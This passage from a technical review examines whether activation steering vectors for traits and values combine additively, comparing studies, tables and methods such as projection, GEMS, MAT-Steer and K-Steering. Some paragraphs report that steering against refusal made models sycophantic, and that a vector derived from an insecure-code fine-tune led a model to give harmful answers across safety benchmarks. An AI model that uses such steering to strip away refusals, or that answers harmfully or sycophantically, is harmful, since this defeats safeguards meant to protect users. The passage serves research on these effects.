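*PERSONA*, which reported the additive pair Inventive with Nervous, built its vectors by the same recipe as Zeng and colleagues, and both studies steered Qwen models of similar size at layer 20. However, *PERSONA* used a coefficient of 1, while Zeng and colleagues' larger study used 2.5. If the response is smooth, an interaction that removes 5% of the combined effect at a coefficient of 1 would remove 12.5% at 2.5. That increase is noticeable but too small to explain most of the failures, unless the text also breaks down at higher strengths. Repeating the 171 pairs with a coefficient of 1 would show how much of the disagreement comes from strength.

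The choice of pairs probably matters as well. Inventive and Nervous hardly affect each other's scores, which makes them an easy case. Even at the higher strength, 35 of the 120 pairs without a default trait counted as constructive. Someone who tried five of the 120 at random would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that worked, so a few successful examples can turn up even when most pairs fail.

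Overlap between the vectors is a less convincing explanation. Zeng and colleagues found a higher average cosine similarity in constructive pairs than in dominant ones. Nearly perpendicular vectors also produced side effects in the 35-billion-parameter model.

The studies also define success differently. In PERSONA, adding the Inventive vector hardly changed the Nervous score, but that score was only about 45, so the pair would not count as constructive under Zeng and colleagues' definition. It would not count as dominant or destructive either. A pair in which both traits fell from 90 to 71 would still count as constructive.

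## Whether directions for values can be added

A value direction is a steering vector built to strengthen a value, such as honesty or care for others. Researchers build and add value directions like other steering vectors, but the results are harder to judge. A reply can be both formal and cheerful, so if adding the vectors for those two styles weakens one of them, the method is probably at fault. But some questions require a choice between two values, and then a low score on one may be unavoidable.

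Few experiments have added several value directions together. Most steer one value and measure the effect on it, and sometimes on others. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, steered ten values one at a time. They report from preliminary tests that existing methods for controlling several concepts may work poorly for values, because it is hard to give each value its intended weight in the text.

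Results for traits and styles are partial evidence about value vectors, which pass through the same layers and so should have the same problems with overlap, dilution and excessive length. But a test of writing styles can't show how often two values conflict, or whether a model acts on a value when doing so has a downside.

### Telling interference from conflict

When the sum of two vectors fails to produce a reply that serves both values, the cause is interference if such a reply is possible and a real conflict if it isn't. Which one applies depends on the question. For example, a painter might ask whether a weak painting of theirs is good enough for an exhibition. A longer reply can be frank about the painting and still comfort the painter. If the painter accepts only "yes" or "no", no method can produce a reply that is both frank and comforting, because the frank answer is "no" and the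 comforting one is "yes".

The table shows made-up ratings from 0 to 10, averaged over many such requests. In the yes-or-no setting, "no" rates 10 for frankness and 0 for comfort, and "yes" rates 0 for frankness and 10 for comfort, so the average frankness and comfort ratings always add up to 10.

| Method | Letter: frankness | Letter: comfort | Yes or no: frankness | Yes or no: comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
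| Frankness vector | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Comfort vector | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum of both vectors | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt asking for both | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Vector from letters showing both | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The sum scores the same in both settings, so its scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. When prompted, the model can write letters that are both frank and comforting, so the sum's failure on letters is due to interference. If a vector built from letters that show both values works at the same length as the sum, then one added vector is enough to produce such letters, and the problem is adding two separate ones. If that vector fails where the prompt succeeds, the problem may be steering in general.

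When a prompt fails to produce a reply that rates high on both values, the values may conflict, or the model may just be bad at writing such replies. A person could show that the values are compatible by writing one. Both ratings need to come from the same reply, because averages of 7 and 7 could come from a model that scores 10 and 4 on half of its replies and 4 and 10 on the rest.

Many test questions about values are dilemmas. For example, Jin and colleagues test achievement by asking whether someone should make a risky investment that could greatly improve his finances. That question sets achievement against security. No answer puts both first, so a low score after adding the vectors for both values would not be evidence of interference.

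Values can also conflict without steering vectors. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses prompts to set the strength of several values. Prompting a model for strong universalism (concern for all people and for nature) can lower its conformity, even when the prompt also calls for more conformity. This conflict must come from the values themselves or from how the model represents them.

### Sums of value vectors compared with prompts

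In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) compared steering with sums of value vectors to prompting for the same values. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on climate questions with four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. Each vector is the average difference between the model's activations when it plays a persona that holds the value and its activations when it receives a neutral prompt.

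They then requested two, three or all four values at once on 100 questions. For each value, a judge model decided whether the steered or the unsteered reply emphasized it more, with ties counting as half a win. The table shows how well the pattern of changes matched the request. A score of 1 means the requested values rose and the others fell by equal amounts, and −1 means the reverse. The corrected sum uses coefficients that compensate for overlap between the vectors.

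| Values requested | Plain sum | Corrected sum | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, social justice | −0.34 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Technology, future ethics | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy, future ethics | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy, technology, social justice | −0.91 | −0.42 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, social justice, future ethics | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| All four | −0.65 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The prompt always matched the request at least roughly, so conflict between the values is unlikely to explain the plain sum's poor results. But the prompt had an advantage, because it also listed the values not to emphasise. The request for all four values is the fairest comparison, since there were no values to avoid emphasising. For that request, the plain sum lowered the average emphasis on the four values, while the prompt raised it. The prompt's score of 0.58 doesn't prove that all four rose together,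 though, because raising one value and leaving the others unchanged would score 0.50.

Weak vectors may explain some of the failures. When Pan and colleagues added the uncorrected vectors one at a time, the steered reply won only 51.9% of comparisons for technology and 52.7% for social justice, where 50% means no effect. In the sums, each vector had a half, a third or a quarter of the total weight, which probably weakened its effect further.

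The results are also noisy. About half of the comparisons in the main experiment were ties, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a win rate over 100 questions. Five requests left out at least one value. Across these, the win rate for requested values was on average 2.6 points lower than for the others with the plain sum, 1.9 points higher with the corrected sum and 6.2 points higher with the prompt. The difference between the two sums was not statistically significant.

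Some of the trade-off between values may be real, because a short reply has limited room. In a separate test without steering, Pan and colleagues used a persona prompt for each value in turn. The prompts for the other three values each lowered accuracy by 0.75 to 1 point on a ten-point scale.

### How steering one value changes others

In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues steer one value and measure spillover, the effect on the other values. Their vectors in the Llama model overlap heavily, with cosines between 0.54 and 0.87. If emphasis rose in proportion to the cosines, steering that gives a 55.2% win rate on the target value should give nearly 54% on the others. The measured average was 49.4%, so emphasis on the other values did not rise. In Qwen2.5-7B the vectors overlapped less on average, yet the other values rose almost as much as the target, with a win rate of 57.1% compared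 with 59.6% for the target. Overlap was therefore a poor guide to spillover in both models.

Pan and colleagues also report that plain steering fails when the list of values grows from four to eight or ten, because the other values then rise more than the target. They attribute this to interference among jointly steered values, but each request named a single value, so plain steering added only one vector whatever the list's length. The longer lists changed which values were steered and scored. With a list of 12 values, plain steering did about as well as with four.

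A theory from psychology predicts which values should move together. Shalom Schwartz arranges basic human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism side by side and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 values in Qwen3.5-9B and compared the cosines between them with the angles between the values on this circle. For vectors that average the differences between paired activations, the rank correlation was 0.46. Vectors trained directly to favour the right answers steered their target values about as well, but their correlations were 0.12 or lower. The averaged vectors also had more predictable side effects, tending to favour neighbouring values over opposing ones.

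Vectors that fit the circle can still lose much of their effect when added. On a perfect circle, values 144 degrees apart have a cosine of −0.81, so adding their vectors at equal strength leaves each with only 19% of its shift. People can value both self-direction and conformity and apply them to different questions, but the added vectors would largely cancel on every question, including those where the two values don't conflict.

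Abootorabi and colleagues also subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before calculating the cosines, which removes whatever the vectors have in common. This common part builds up when the original vectors are added, as it did with Deng's three vectors. If two vectors differ from it in exactly opposite ways, their sum contains nothing specific to either value. A large common part can also make opposing values look similar. Jin and colleagues, who did not subtract it, found that security and self-direction had similar directions in Llama 2, although they are opposing values in Schwartz's theory.

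Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, found less support for Schwartz's theory. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B a questionnaire on 17 values. They tried to shift the answers by using role descriptions or by amplifying single features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many narrower parts. They then used the answers to infer a graph of which values influence which others.

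When one value changed on new questions, the values that the graph predicted would also change did so in 57% to 74% of cases, while the other values changed in 46% to 56%. With a graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory, the predicted values changed less often than the others in all four comparisons. Kang and colleagues counted any change in either direction, so random variation in the answers may account for many of the unpredicted changes.

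Steering can also affect values that seem unrelated to its target. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then scored them on 18 datasets. Removing refusal often made the models more sycophantic and lowered their scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. A test of two value vectors could miss such changes if it scores only those two values.

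Even a vector from one narrow task can change behaviour broadly. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the differences between their activations. When they added this vector to the original model, the model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, including disinformation and financial advice. Without the vector, it gave almost none.

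Some of this breadth comes from the benchmarks, which consist of harmful requests that a safe model refuses. Weakening refusal alone could therefore raise the score in every category. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors weakened refusal. But the effect is much wider than insecure code, whether the cause is a general change in values or a loss of refusal.

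### Values that are already near the maximum

Developers train chat models to be honest, fair and unwilling to help with harm, so these models often score near the maximum on tests of these values even without steering. Suppose a model answers honestly on 95% of 200 questions, and adding either of two vectors alone raises this to 98%. If adding both also gives 98%, the interaction term is −3 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the four scores are independent. We can't tell from these scores whether the vectors interfere, the 100% maximum limits the combined gain, or the result is due to chance.

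Siu and colleagues had this problem with refusal. Their models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests before steering, which left little room to test vectors that increase refusal. Those vectors also tend to make models refuse everything, so the researchers tested only vectors that reduce refusal.

Their vectors against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. They suggest this is probably because the starting scores were high. But their measure divides the improvement by the remaining gap, so a high starting score should not by itself lower the result. The last errors may be harder to correct, or the vectors may not capture fairness well.

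Subtracting a vector, as in *PERSONA*, can leave more room for steering to have a measurable effect, and so can a prompt. Jin and colleagues told Llama 2 to play someone who violates a value, then steered it towards that value. Steering succeeded about as often as it did without the role. A pair of vectors could be tested in the same way, but the test would measure how well they overcome a role instruction, which may differ from how they affect a model's ordinary behaviour.

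Researchers could also use a base model, which has not yet been trained as a chat assistant, but a pair of value vectors that adds well there may not do so in a chat model. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the correlation between averaged vectors and Schwartz's circle fell from 0.46 in the base model to 0.24 in the chat version, so the relations between value vectors seem to change with training.

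Some values start low. On climate questions, Llama 3.1 8B with weak steering scored about 6 out of 10 for accuracy but only about 1 for social justice, which leaves plenty of room to raise emphasis on social justice. However, a model can put more emphasis on a value without being more likely to act on it.

### A commitment or the words that go with it

A vector that captures a commitment to a value should change what a model recommends or does across many situations, including those where nobody mentions the value, while one that captures only wording would make the model use the value's vocabulary. Both would score well with a judge that rewards value-related words.

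The examples used to build a vector can introduce such wording by accident. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the supporting sentences were not among the most frequent in the opposing ones. These 22 included "digital", "online" and "financial", so the vector could easily have represented computer security or money. Asking GPT-4o to keep the situation the same in both sentences of a pair cut the number to eight, and the new vectors steered better.

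Jin and colleagues also checked which words each vector makes more likely. The security vector favoured "security" and "diligence", and the benevolence vector "volunteer". They take this as support for the vectors, but a vector that captured only wording would give the same result. The steered model's answers to dilemmas are stronger evidence, because the model has to recommend something. Three human raters judged that answers steered with these vectors put the intended value first in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 52% for the usual averaged vectors.

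The full method steers only when a classifier detects that a question concerns the value. The average score on four unrelated knowledge tests fell from 0.476 to 0.272 without this check, but only to 0.455 with it. The check protects the model's other abilities, but the method does nothing when the classifier misses a relevant question.

Pan and colleagues' judge compares how much replies emphasise a value, and a change of framing can raise that emphasis. When asked how pollution in Los Angeles compares with the 1970s, the model with the corrected social justice vector still gave figures for the improvement but discussed them in terms of vulnerable communities. The social justice rating rose from 0 out of 5 with the plain vector to 4 with the corrected one, and accuracy did not change. The wording of the judge's question also affects the result. In a direct comparison, the judge chose the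 corrected reply over the plain one on 20 of 50 items when asked which "places more emphasis" on the value, and on 33 when asked which prioritises it.

Some results are evidence that value vectors don't depend only on the exact words of their examples. Abootorabi and colleagues paraphrased all their questions and answers and still found that averaged vectors fitted the circle better than trained ones. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) reports that value vectors built from Chinese text also raised value ratings in five other languages. The vectors could still represent the topic of a value, which paraphrase and translation both preserve.

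Recognising the vocabulary of a value may also be easier than changing what a model does. Frising and Balcells's personality directions clearly separated adjectives from opposite ends of each trait but had limited influence on open-ended answers.

A more demanding test is to make two values compete and see which one the reply favours. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) does this, using a judge to rate the replies. It steers each pair of values with the main direction found in fifteen other pairs, so the direction can't depend on examples of the pair being tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering forwards or backwards along this direction shifted the balance between the two values, although strong steering made the text less coherent. A test of honesty and care together could include requests where the two conflict and requests that allow both, and check whether the model admits an unwelcome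 mistake as well as how kindly it writes.

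## Methods that try to prevent interference

Several methods are meant to combine traits without the losses that plain sums often cause. Some remove the overlap between vectors or limit the total push, and others change how the vectors are trained or when they are applied. A few don't add fixed vectors at all. When one of these methods works, it may be because the original vectors do combine, or because new training has replaced combining them. Someone could predict an untested combination from results for single vectors only in the first case.

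### Removing the overlap

The usual way to remove overlap is projection, also known as orthogonalising. If the politeness vector p and the cheerfulness vector c both have length 1, one subtracts from c its part along p:

c′ = c − (c · p) p

If the cosine between c and p is 0.6, c′ is c − 0.6p, which is perpendicular to p. For more than two vectors, the Gram–Schmidt procedure subtracts from each vector its components along all the earlier ones.

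The new sum is p + (c − 0.6p), or 0.4p + c. Projection therefore can't produce any direction that reweighting the original vectors couldn't. Although it appears to change only c, it lowers the coefficient of p in the sum from 1 to 0.4.

The result depends on the order of the vectors, since starting from c gives p + 0.4c instead. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025), a physics paper, contrasts Gram–Schmidt with Löwdin's symmetric method, which treats all the vectors alike, so their order doesn't matter. But for two vectors added at equal strength, the symmetric method shortens the plain sum without changing its direction.

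| Method | Resulting sum | Shift along p | Shift along c | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | p + c | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| Overlap removed from c | 0.4p + c | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Overlap removed from p | p + 0.4c | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Symmetric method | 0.79p + 0.79c | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Corrected coefficients | 0.625p + 0.625c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Only the last row gives both traits the intended shift. Pan and colleagues also correct their sums of value vectors by choosing coefficients that compensate for overlap.

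Projection can also make matters worse when two vectors partly oppose each other. Ghasemi and colleagues' "concise" and "expert" vectors have a cosine of −0.45, so each keeps 55% of its shift when the two are added at equal strength. Removing the second vector's overlap with the first restores the first's shift to 100% but reduces the second's to 35%.

A different problem arises when the part that two vectors share produces the trait. Suppose the vectors for rudeness and anger have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain hostility. Projecting the anger vector against the rudeness vector removes 80% of its hostility. This does little harm while the rudeness vector is at full strength, because that vector still adds hostility to the sum. But if a user turns rudeness down to 0.2, the sum has only 40% of the hostility that the anger vector had alone. A user who wanted an angry but fairly polite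 reply may get one that is hardly angry.

The evidence that projection alone prevents interference is weak. It removed little of the side effect that Bhandari and colleagues measured between openness and neuroticism, and it did not preserve the style or coherence of the pairs that Subbiah and colleagues tested. Later layers can still make perpendicular vectors interact.

### Keeping the size fixed

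Deng's method, GEMS, combines projection with a limit on size. It changes the output of the attention part in 12 successive layers of Qwen3.5-4B:

1. Remove from each trait vector its part along the current attention output and along the earlier trait vectors, then rescale what remains to length 1.
2. Mix the attention output's own direction u with the new vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, and give the mixture the original output's length:

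   new output = ‖old output‖ × (w₀u + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃), where w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

3. Apply the change fully at layer 14 and more weakly towards both ends of the range.

The three trait weights are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which makes w₀ about 0.99. Each attention output therefore turns by less than 9 degrees.

Deng tested whether the model could still do arithmetic while steered towards empathy, accountability and a terse style. The test used the first 50 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which Deng measured on the version of the model without chat training.

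| Set-up | Problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 (92%) | 14.8 |
| GEMS | 49 of 50 (98%) | 15.2 |
| GEMS without projection | 46 of 50 (92%) | 15.5 |
| GEMS at equal strength in all 12 layers | 48 of 50 (96%) | 16.1 |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer output | 2 of 50 (4%) | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 of 50 (4%) | 25,173 |

GEMS clearly avoids the collapse. But it solved only three more problems than the unsteered model, and three of the unsteered model's four failures were replies that looped until they reached the length limit. So the result is not evidence that steering improved the model's maths.

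Fixing the length does not seem to be enough, since the version applied to the whole layer output also did that and still failed. Deng attributes the failure to that version disturbing the factual knowledge in the feed-forward parts. The size of the change could also explain it, because a rule that keeps the length fixed still allows large changes of direction. In Deng's measurements on another prompt, the residual stream had a length of about 10.5 at layer 14. Turning it by the same angle moves it about 1.6 units, while a plain sum with weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 moves it at most 0.24.

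A maths score also can't show whether the traits appeared, because the model would solve 46 problems even if the method did nothing. Deng's sample texts change as vectors are added, and in the memo written with all three, the writer is blunter and takes more blame. But no test compares the strength of each trait under GEMS with its strength under a single vector, so an interaction term can't be calculated.

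The projection step may also have nearly removed one of the traits. The three vectors had cosines of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.84 at layer 14. If we ignore their overlap with the attention output, the combination that GEMS adds can be rewritten in terms of the original vectors as

−0.02 × empathy + 0.10 × accountability + 0.08 × terseness.

Empathy has the largest weight in the settings, but its weight in the sum is slightly negative. The activation still moves 0.12 units along the empathy vector, but only because that vector overlaps with the other two. Whether this matters depends on whether the shared part represents empathy.

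One of Deng's tests is weak evidence that it does matter. In the memo scenario, steering with all three vectors made words associated with accountability more likely on 78% of prompts and those associated with terseness on 70%, but those associated with empathy on only 58%, which could be chance. Deng suggests that the unsteered text already contained much of the empathy vocabulary. In a second scenario, about moral reasoning, the first vector's words became more likely on 88% of prompts, so the problem doesn't always occur.

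Deng's evidence that projection keeps the traits separate has a similar weakness, because Deng measures the shift along perpendicular directions like those GEMS adds, in which "more of the second trait" partly means "less of the first". GEMS adds the original vectors with no training, so it comes closer than most of these methods to testing whether they compose, but so far it shows only that a model keeps working when three small vectors are added.

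### Training vectors for use together

Adding one steering vector changes the activations that later vectors are added to. Hoppe and colleagues address this problem with Sequential Adaptive Steering, in which each vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates text high in a Big Five trait from text low in it. They train the first classifier on ordinary activations. For the second, they also run the texts with the first vector added at random strengths, and train on a mixture of steered and unsteered activations. They train each later classifier on activations that include the effects of all the earlier vectors.

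This amounts to a learned form of projection. Turning up extraversion doesn't change whether a text counts as agreeable, so the agreeableness classifier does better if it ignores the direction in which extraversion moves the activations. Unlike ordinary projection, the training uses the shift at the later layer, after the layers in between have transformed it. The cosines between the trained vectors were much smaller than those between vectors trained independently. But the order still matters, and the method can discard a shared part that a trait needs, because the training treats "the shared subspace as noise".

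Hoppe and colleagues tested one combination in Llama 3 8B: high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model wrote short answers to a 44-item questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 5.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
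| Added at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The vectors trained in sequence moved all three traits well in the intended direction, while the independent ones barely moved them and damaged the text more. The paper's main plot of the combined traits leaves out the independent vectors, on the grounds that they made the text incoherent before the traits moved. The plot therefore shows the new method beating only the unsteered model and a fine-tuned one.

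The comparison in the table may also be uneven. When setting a vector's range of strengths, Hoppe and colleagues allow perplexity to rise by at most 50%. The combination trained in sequence stays within that limit, but the independent vectors raise perplexity by 173%, so a smaller coefficient might have suited them better. In a separate plot of trait scores against perplexity, the new method scores higher at any given perplexity, which partly addresses this concern.

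The last row of the table shows that the choice of layers also mattered. For each trait, Hoppe and colleagues picked the layer where the two groups of texts were furthest apart relative to their spread. With random layers instead, two of the three traits hardly changed and the third, extraversion, fell.

This is still steering by addition, and a user can change the coefficients afterwards without more training. The result suggests that vectors can be made to combine, at least for this set of traits. It provides less evidence about whether independently built vectors will combine. It also doesn't establish additivity, because the paper doesn't report each vector's effect on all three traits at the strength used in the combination.

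### Choosing when to add each vector

A plain sum applies every vector to every token, whether or not the trait is relevant there. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduce MAT-Steer, which gives each vector v a gate. The gate G is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's activation h:

h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

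In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". The method then rescales h′ to the length of h.

Training adjusts the vectors and gates together, mainly to make activations from bad answers resemble those from good ones. Three penalties reduce conflict: one keeps the gates closed on activations that are already good, one discourages opening many gates on the rest, and one pushes the vectors towards right angles with each other.

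Steering Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. The best rival steering method scored 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1% on the same tests. Nguyen and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately on the truthfulness questions.

| Version | Accuracy |
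|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% |
| Main objective only | 53.8% |
| Main objective and right angles | 54.4% |
| Main objective and no change to good activations | 55.5% |
| Main objective and few open gates | 56.7% |
| Everything except rescaling | 59.9% |
| Everything | 61.9% |

Of the three penalties, the orthogonality penalty helped least, adding about half a point, while the penalty on open gates added almost three. This fits the weak evidence for projection and suggests that avoiding unnecessary steering helps more than adjusting the angles between vectors.

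A further test examined whether the gates pick the right tokens. MAT-Steer scored 61.9% on truthfulness, compared with 58.1% when every token was steered. However, this difference may not isolate the effect of the gates, because the rows in the comparison may come from different models. The unsteered scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while MAT-Steer's match those for Llama.

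The three main tests also do little to test the combined vectors, since each test mostly concerns a single trait. If the gates work well, a question about a common misconception opens mainly the truthfulness gate. This is a sensible way to avoid interference, but it works by seldom adding the vectors at full strength to the same token.

The model was steered for five qualities at once, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, on a set of open-ended requests. GPT-4 judged its replies better than those of the best rival steering method 55.8% of the time. A reply won if its average over the five qualities was higher, so it could win while getting worse on some of them.

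### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, a method by Oozeer and colleagues, replaces fixed vectors with a direction that can differ from token to token. They train a small neural network to classify activations by tone. During generation, the method calculates which change to the current activation would most raise the network's scores for the desired tones, and takes a step in that direction.

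The table shows how much K-Steering raised the probability of the target tones or styles, with the result for averaged steering vectors in brackets.

| Dataset and model | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo 2 7B | 0.37 (0.11) | 0.21 (0.13) | 0.09 (0.04) |
| ToneBank, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.17 (0.12) | 0.17 (0.12) | 0.07 (0.00) |
| ToneBank, Mistral 7B | 0.46 (0.24) | 0.09 (0.12) | 0.07 (0.03) |
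| DebateMix, OLMo 2 7B | 0.56 (0.43) | 0.25 (0.24) | 0.09 (0.04) |
| DebateMix, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 (0.02) | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.09 (0.08) |

K-Steering does better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is Mistral with two tones, although the paper's text reports a win for every model and number of targets. Its lead is usually largest with a single target, where there is nothing to combine, so much of its advantage seems to come from finding better directions for individual tones.

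The method's own formula supports this reading. For two tones, K-Steering maximises the average of the network's two scores, g₁ and g₂. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇(½g₁ + ½g₂) = ½∇g₁ + ½∇g₂

A single K-Steering step towards two tones is therefore the average of the steps it would take for each tone alone, and the main comparison used a single step. The method it was compared with also averages directions, but K-Steering recalculates them for each activation.

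Taking several smaller steps could make use of the network's nonlinearity, because the gradients change along the way. Oozeer and colleagues tested this on six pairs of debating styles, steering towards one style and away from the other. They report that the smaller steps did about as well as single steps over a wider range of strengths. When they steered at every layer, neither K-Steering nor ordinary vectors did clearly better.

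The scoring may also favour K-Steering, because the method optimises one classifier and is then scored by another of the same design, trained on separate data at the last layer. Oozeer and colleagues checked the scores with a judge model, using the combinations where the two methods differed most. The judge agreed with the classifier about which method was better in 10 of 15 cases. In the other five, it rated the averaged vectors higher.

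### A token that means "and"

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* moves steering to the model's input. For each behaviour, such as answering in French, it trains one artificial token that goes after the user's question. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the token, until the model responds to the token as it would to the written instruction.

A second stage trains a composition token, which goes between two behaviour tokens and acts as "and". The behaviour tokens stay fixed during this stage, so the model learns nothing new about the behaviours. The composition token has to work for many different pairs.

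The tests use 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length, capital letters and number of sentences. Four of them, including German and title case, never appeared in the composition token's training. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B produced every requested behaviour when the request included at least one of these four.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
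| Behaviour tokens with composition token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Composition token and instructions together | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Behaviour tokens in a row | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Sum of steering vectors | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The composition token worked with behaviours it had not been trained on, and with three behaviours at once after training only on pairs. No other method here has comparable evidence that it learned something general about combining behaviours. But the advantage over written instructions is smaller in other models, and in the larger Llama model and Gemma the tokens did slightly worse than instructions. Using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone in all seven models.

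The score for summed steering vectors is less informative than it looks. The text they produced was rated 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the model had broken down. A smaller coefficient might have avoided that. Adding a constant vector is also poorly suited to a requirement such as "70 to 90 words", which depends on how much the model has already written. The comparison is weak evidence about sums of vectors for tone or personality.

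The tokens are also not evidence that activations can be added, because the model reads them one after another and combines them through all its layers, as it does with words. Changing their order shifted accuracy by about 5 points on average for pairs and by more than 20 for triples, whereas the order of terms in a sum makes no difference. The method builds on the model's existing ability to follow two instructions at once. No one has yet tested it on traits or values that a program can't check.

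### Building one vector for the combination

Another option is to build a single vector from examples that show both traits, as *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* did with fictional characters. Since only one vector is added, no second one can interfere with it, and its length can be set as for any single vector.

The joint vector depends heavily on how the examples are chosen. The researchers ranked characters by the sum of their two scores, so a character with 95 and 55 ranks the same as one with 75 on both. If one trait varies more between characters, it can dominate the ranking. This may have happened in Gemma 3 4B, where, for 6 of the 12 combinations, one of the two single-trait vectors had almost no positive weight in the best approximation of the joint vector. Ranking characters by the lower of their two scores would select more strictly for both traits.

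The main drawback is the number of vectors required. The methods differ greatly in what they need before a user can choose any combination of ten traits.

| Method | Needed for ten traits | Needed to add another |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or GEMS | 10 vectors | 1 vector |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 10 vectors trained in order | 1 vector trained on shifted activations |
| MAT-Steer | 10 vectors and gates trained together | Training all of them again |
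| K-Steering | 1 classifier | Training the classifier again |
| Steering tokens | 10 tokens and 1 composition token | 1 token |
| Joint vectors | 1,013 vectors for combinations, 10 for single traits | 1,023 for combinations, 1 for the new trait |

Joint vectors replace composition completely, because each combination needs its own examples. They are still useful for checking a summed vector of the same length, as in the example of the frank and comforting letters.

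### What better methods did for word analogies

Researchers on word analogies also looked for better ways to combine vectors. Levy and Goldberg's multiplication method, known as 3CosMul, picks the word x with the highest

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / cos(x, a),

after shifting the cosines so that none is negative. Suppose one candidate has similarities of 0.9 to b and 0.3 to a*, another has 0.6 and 0.55, and both are equally similar to a. Adding prefers the first candidate, by 1.20 to 1.15, but multiplying prefers the second, by 0.33 to 0.27. The gain in Linzen's test was small. Like projection, 3CosMul combines the same vectors by a different rule, so it can't add information that the example pair lacks.

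Learning from more pairs helped more. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) proposed 3CosAvg, which replaces the single offset with the average over many pairs of the same relation:

the word x with the highest cos(x, b + mean of a* − mean of a).

Most steering vectors already have this improvement. LRCos, a classifier method from Drozd and colleagues, did even better. It multiplies a word's similarity to b by the classifier's probability that the word belongs to the right class.

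K-Steering and LRCos both replace a fixed difference vector with a trained classifier. LRCos succeeded without making the word offsets any more parallel, so its success doesn't support the claim that king minus man plus woman gives queen. Similarly, when a classifier or a composition token produces two traits at once, this is evidence that the model can express both together, but not that their steering vectors add.

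A single composition token handled pairs that were absent from its training, whereas LRCos needs a new classifier for every relation. A comparable test for steering vectors would use some pairs of traits to fit a rule for setting the coefficients, then apply that rule unchanged to pairs that include new traits.
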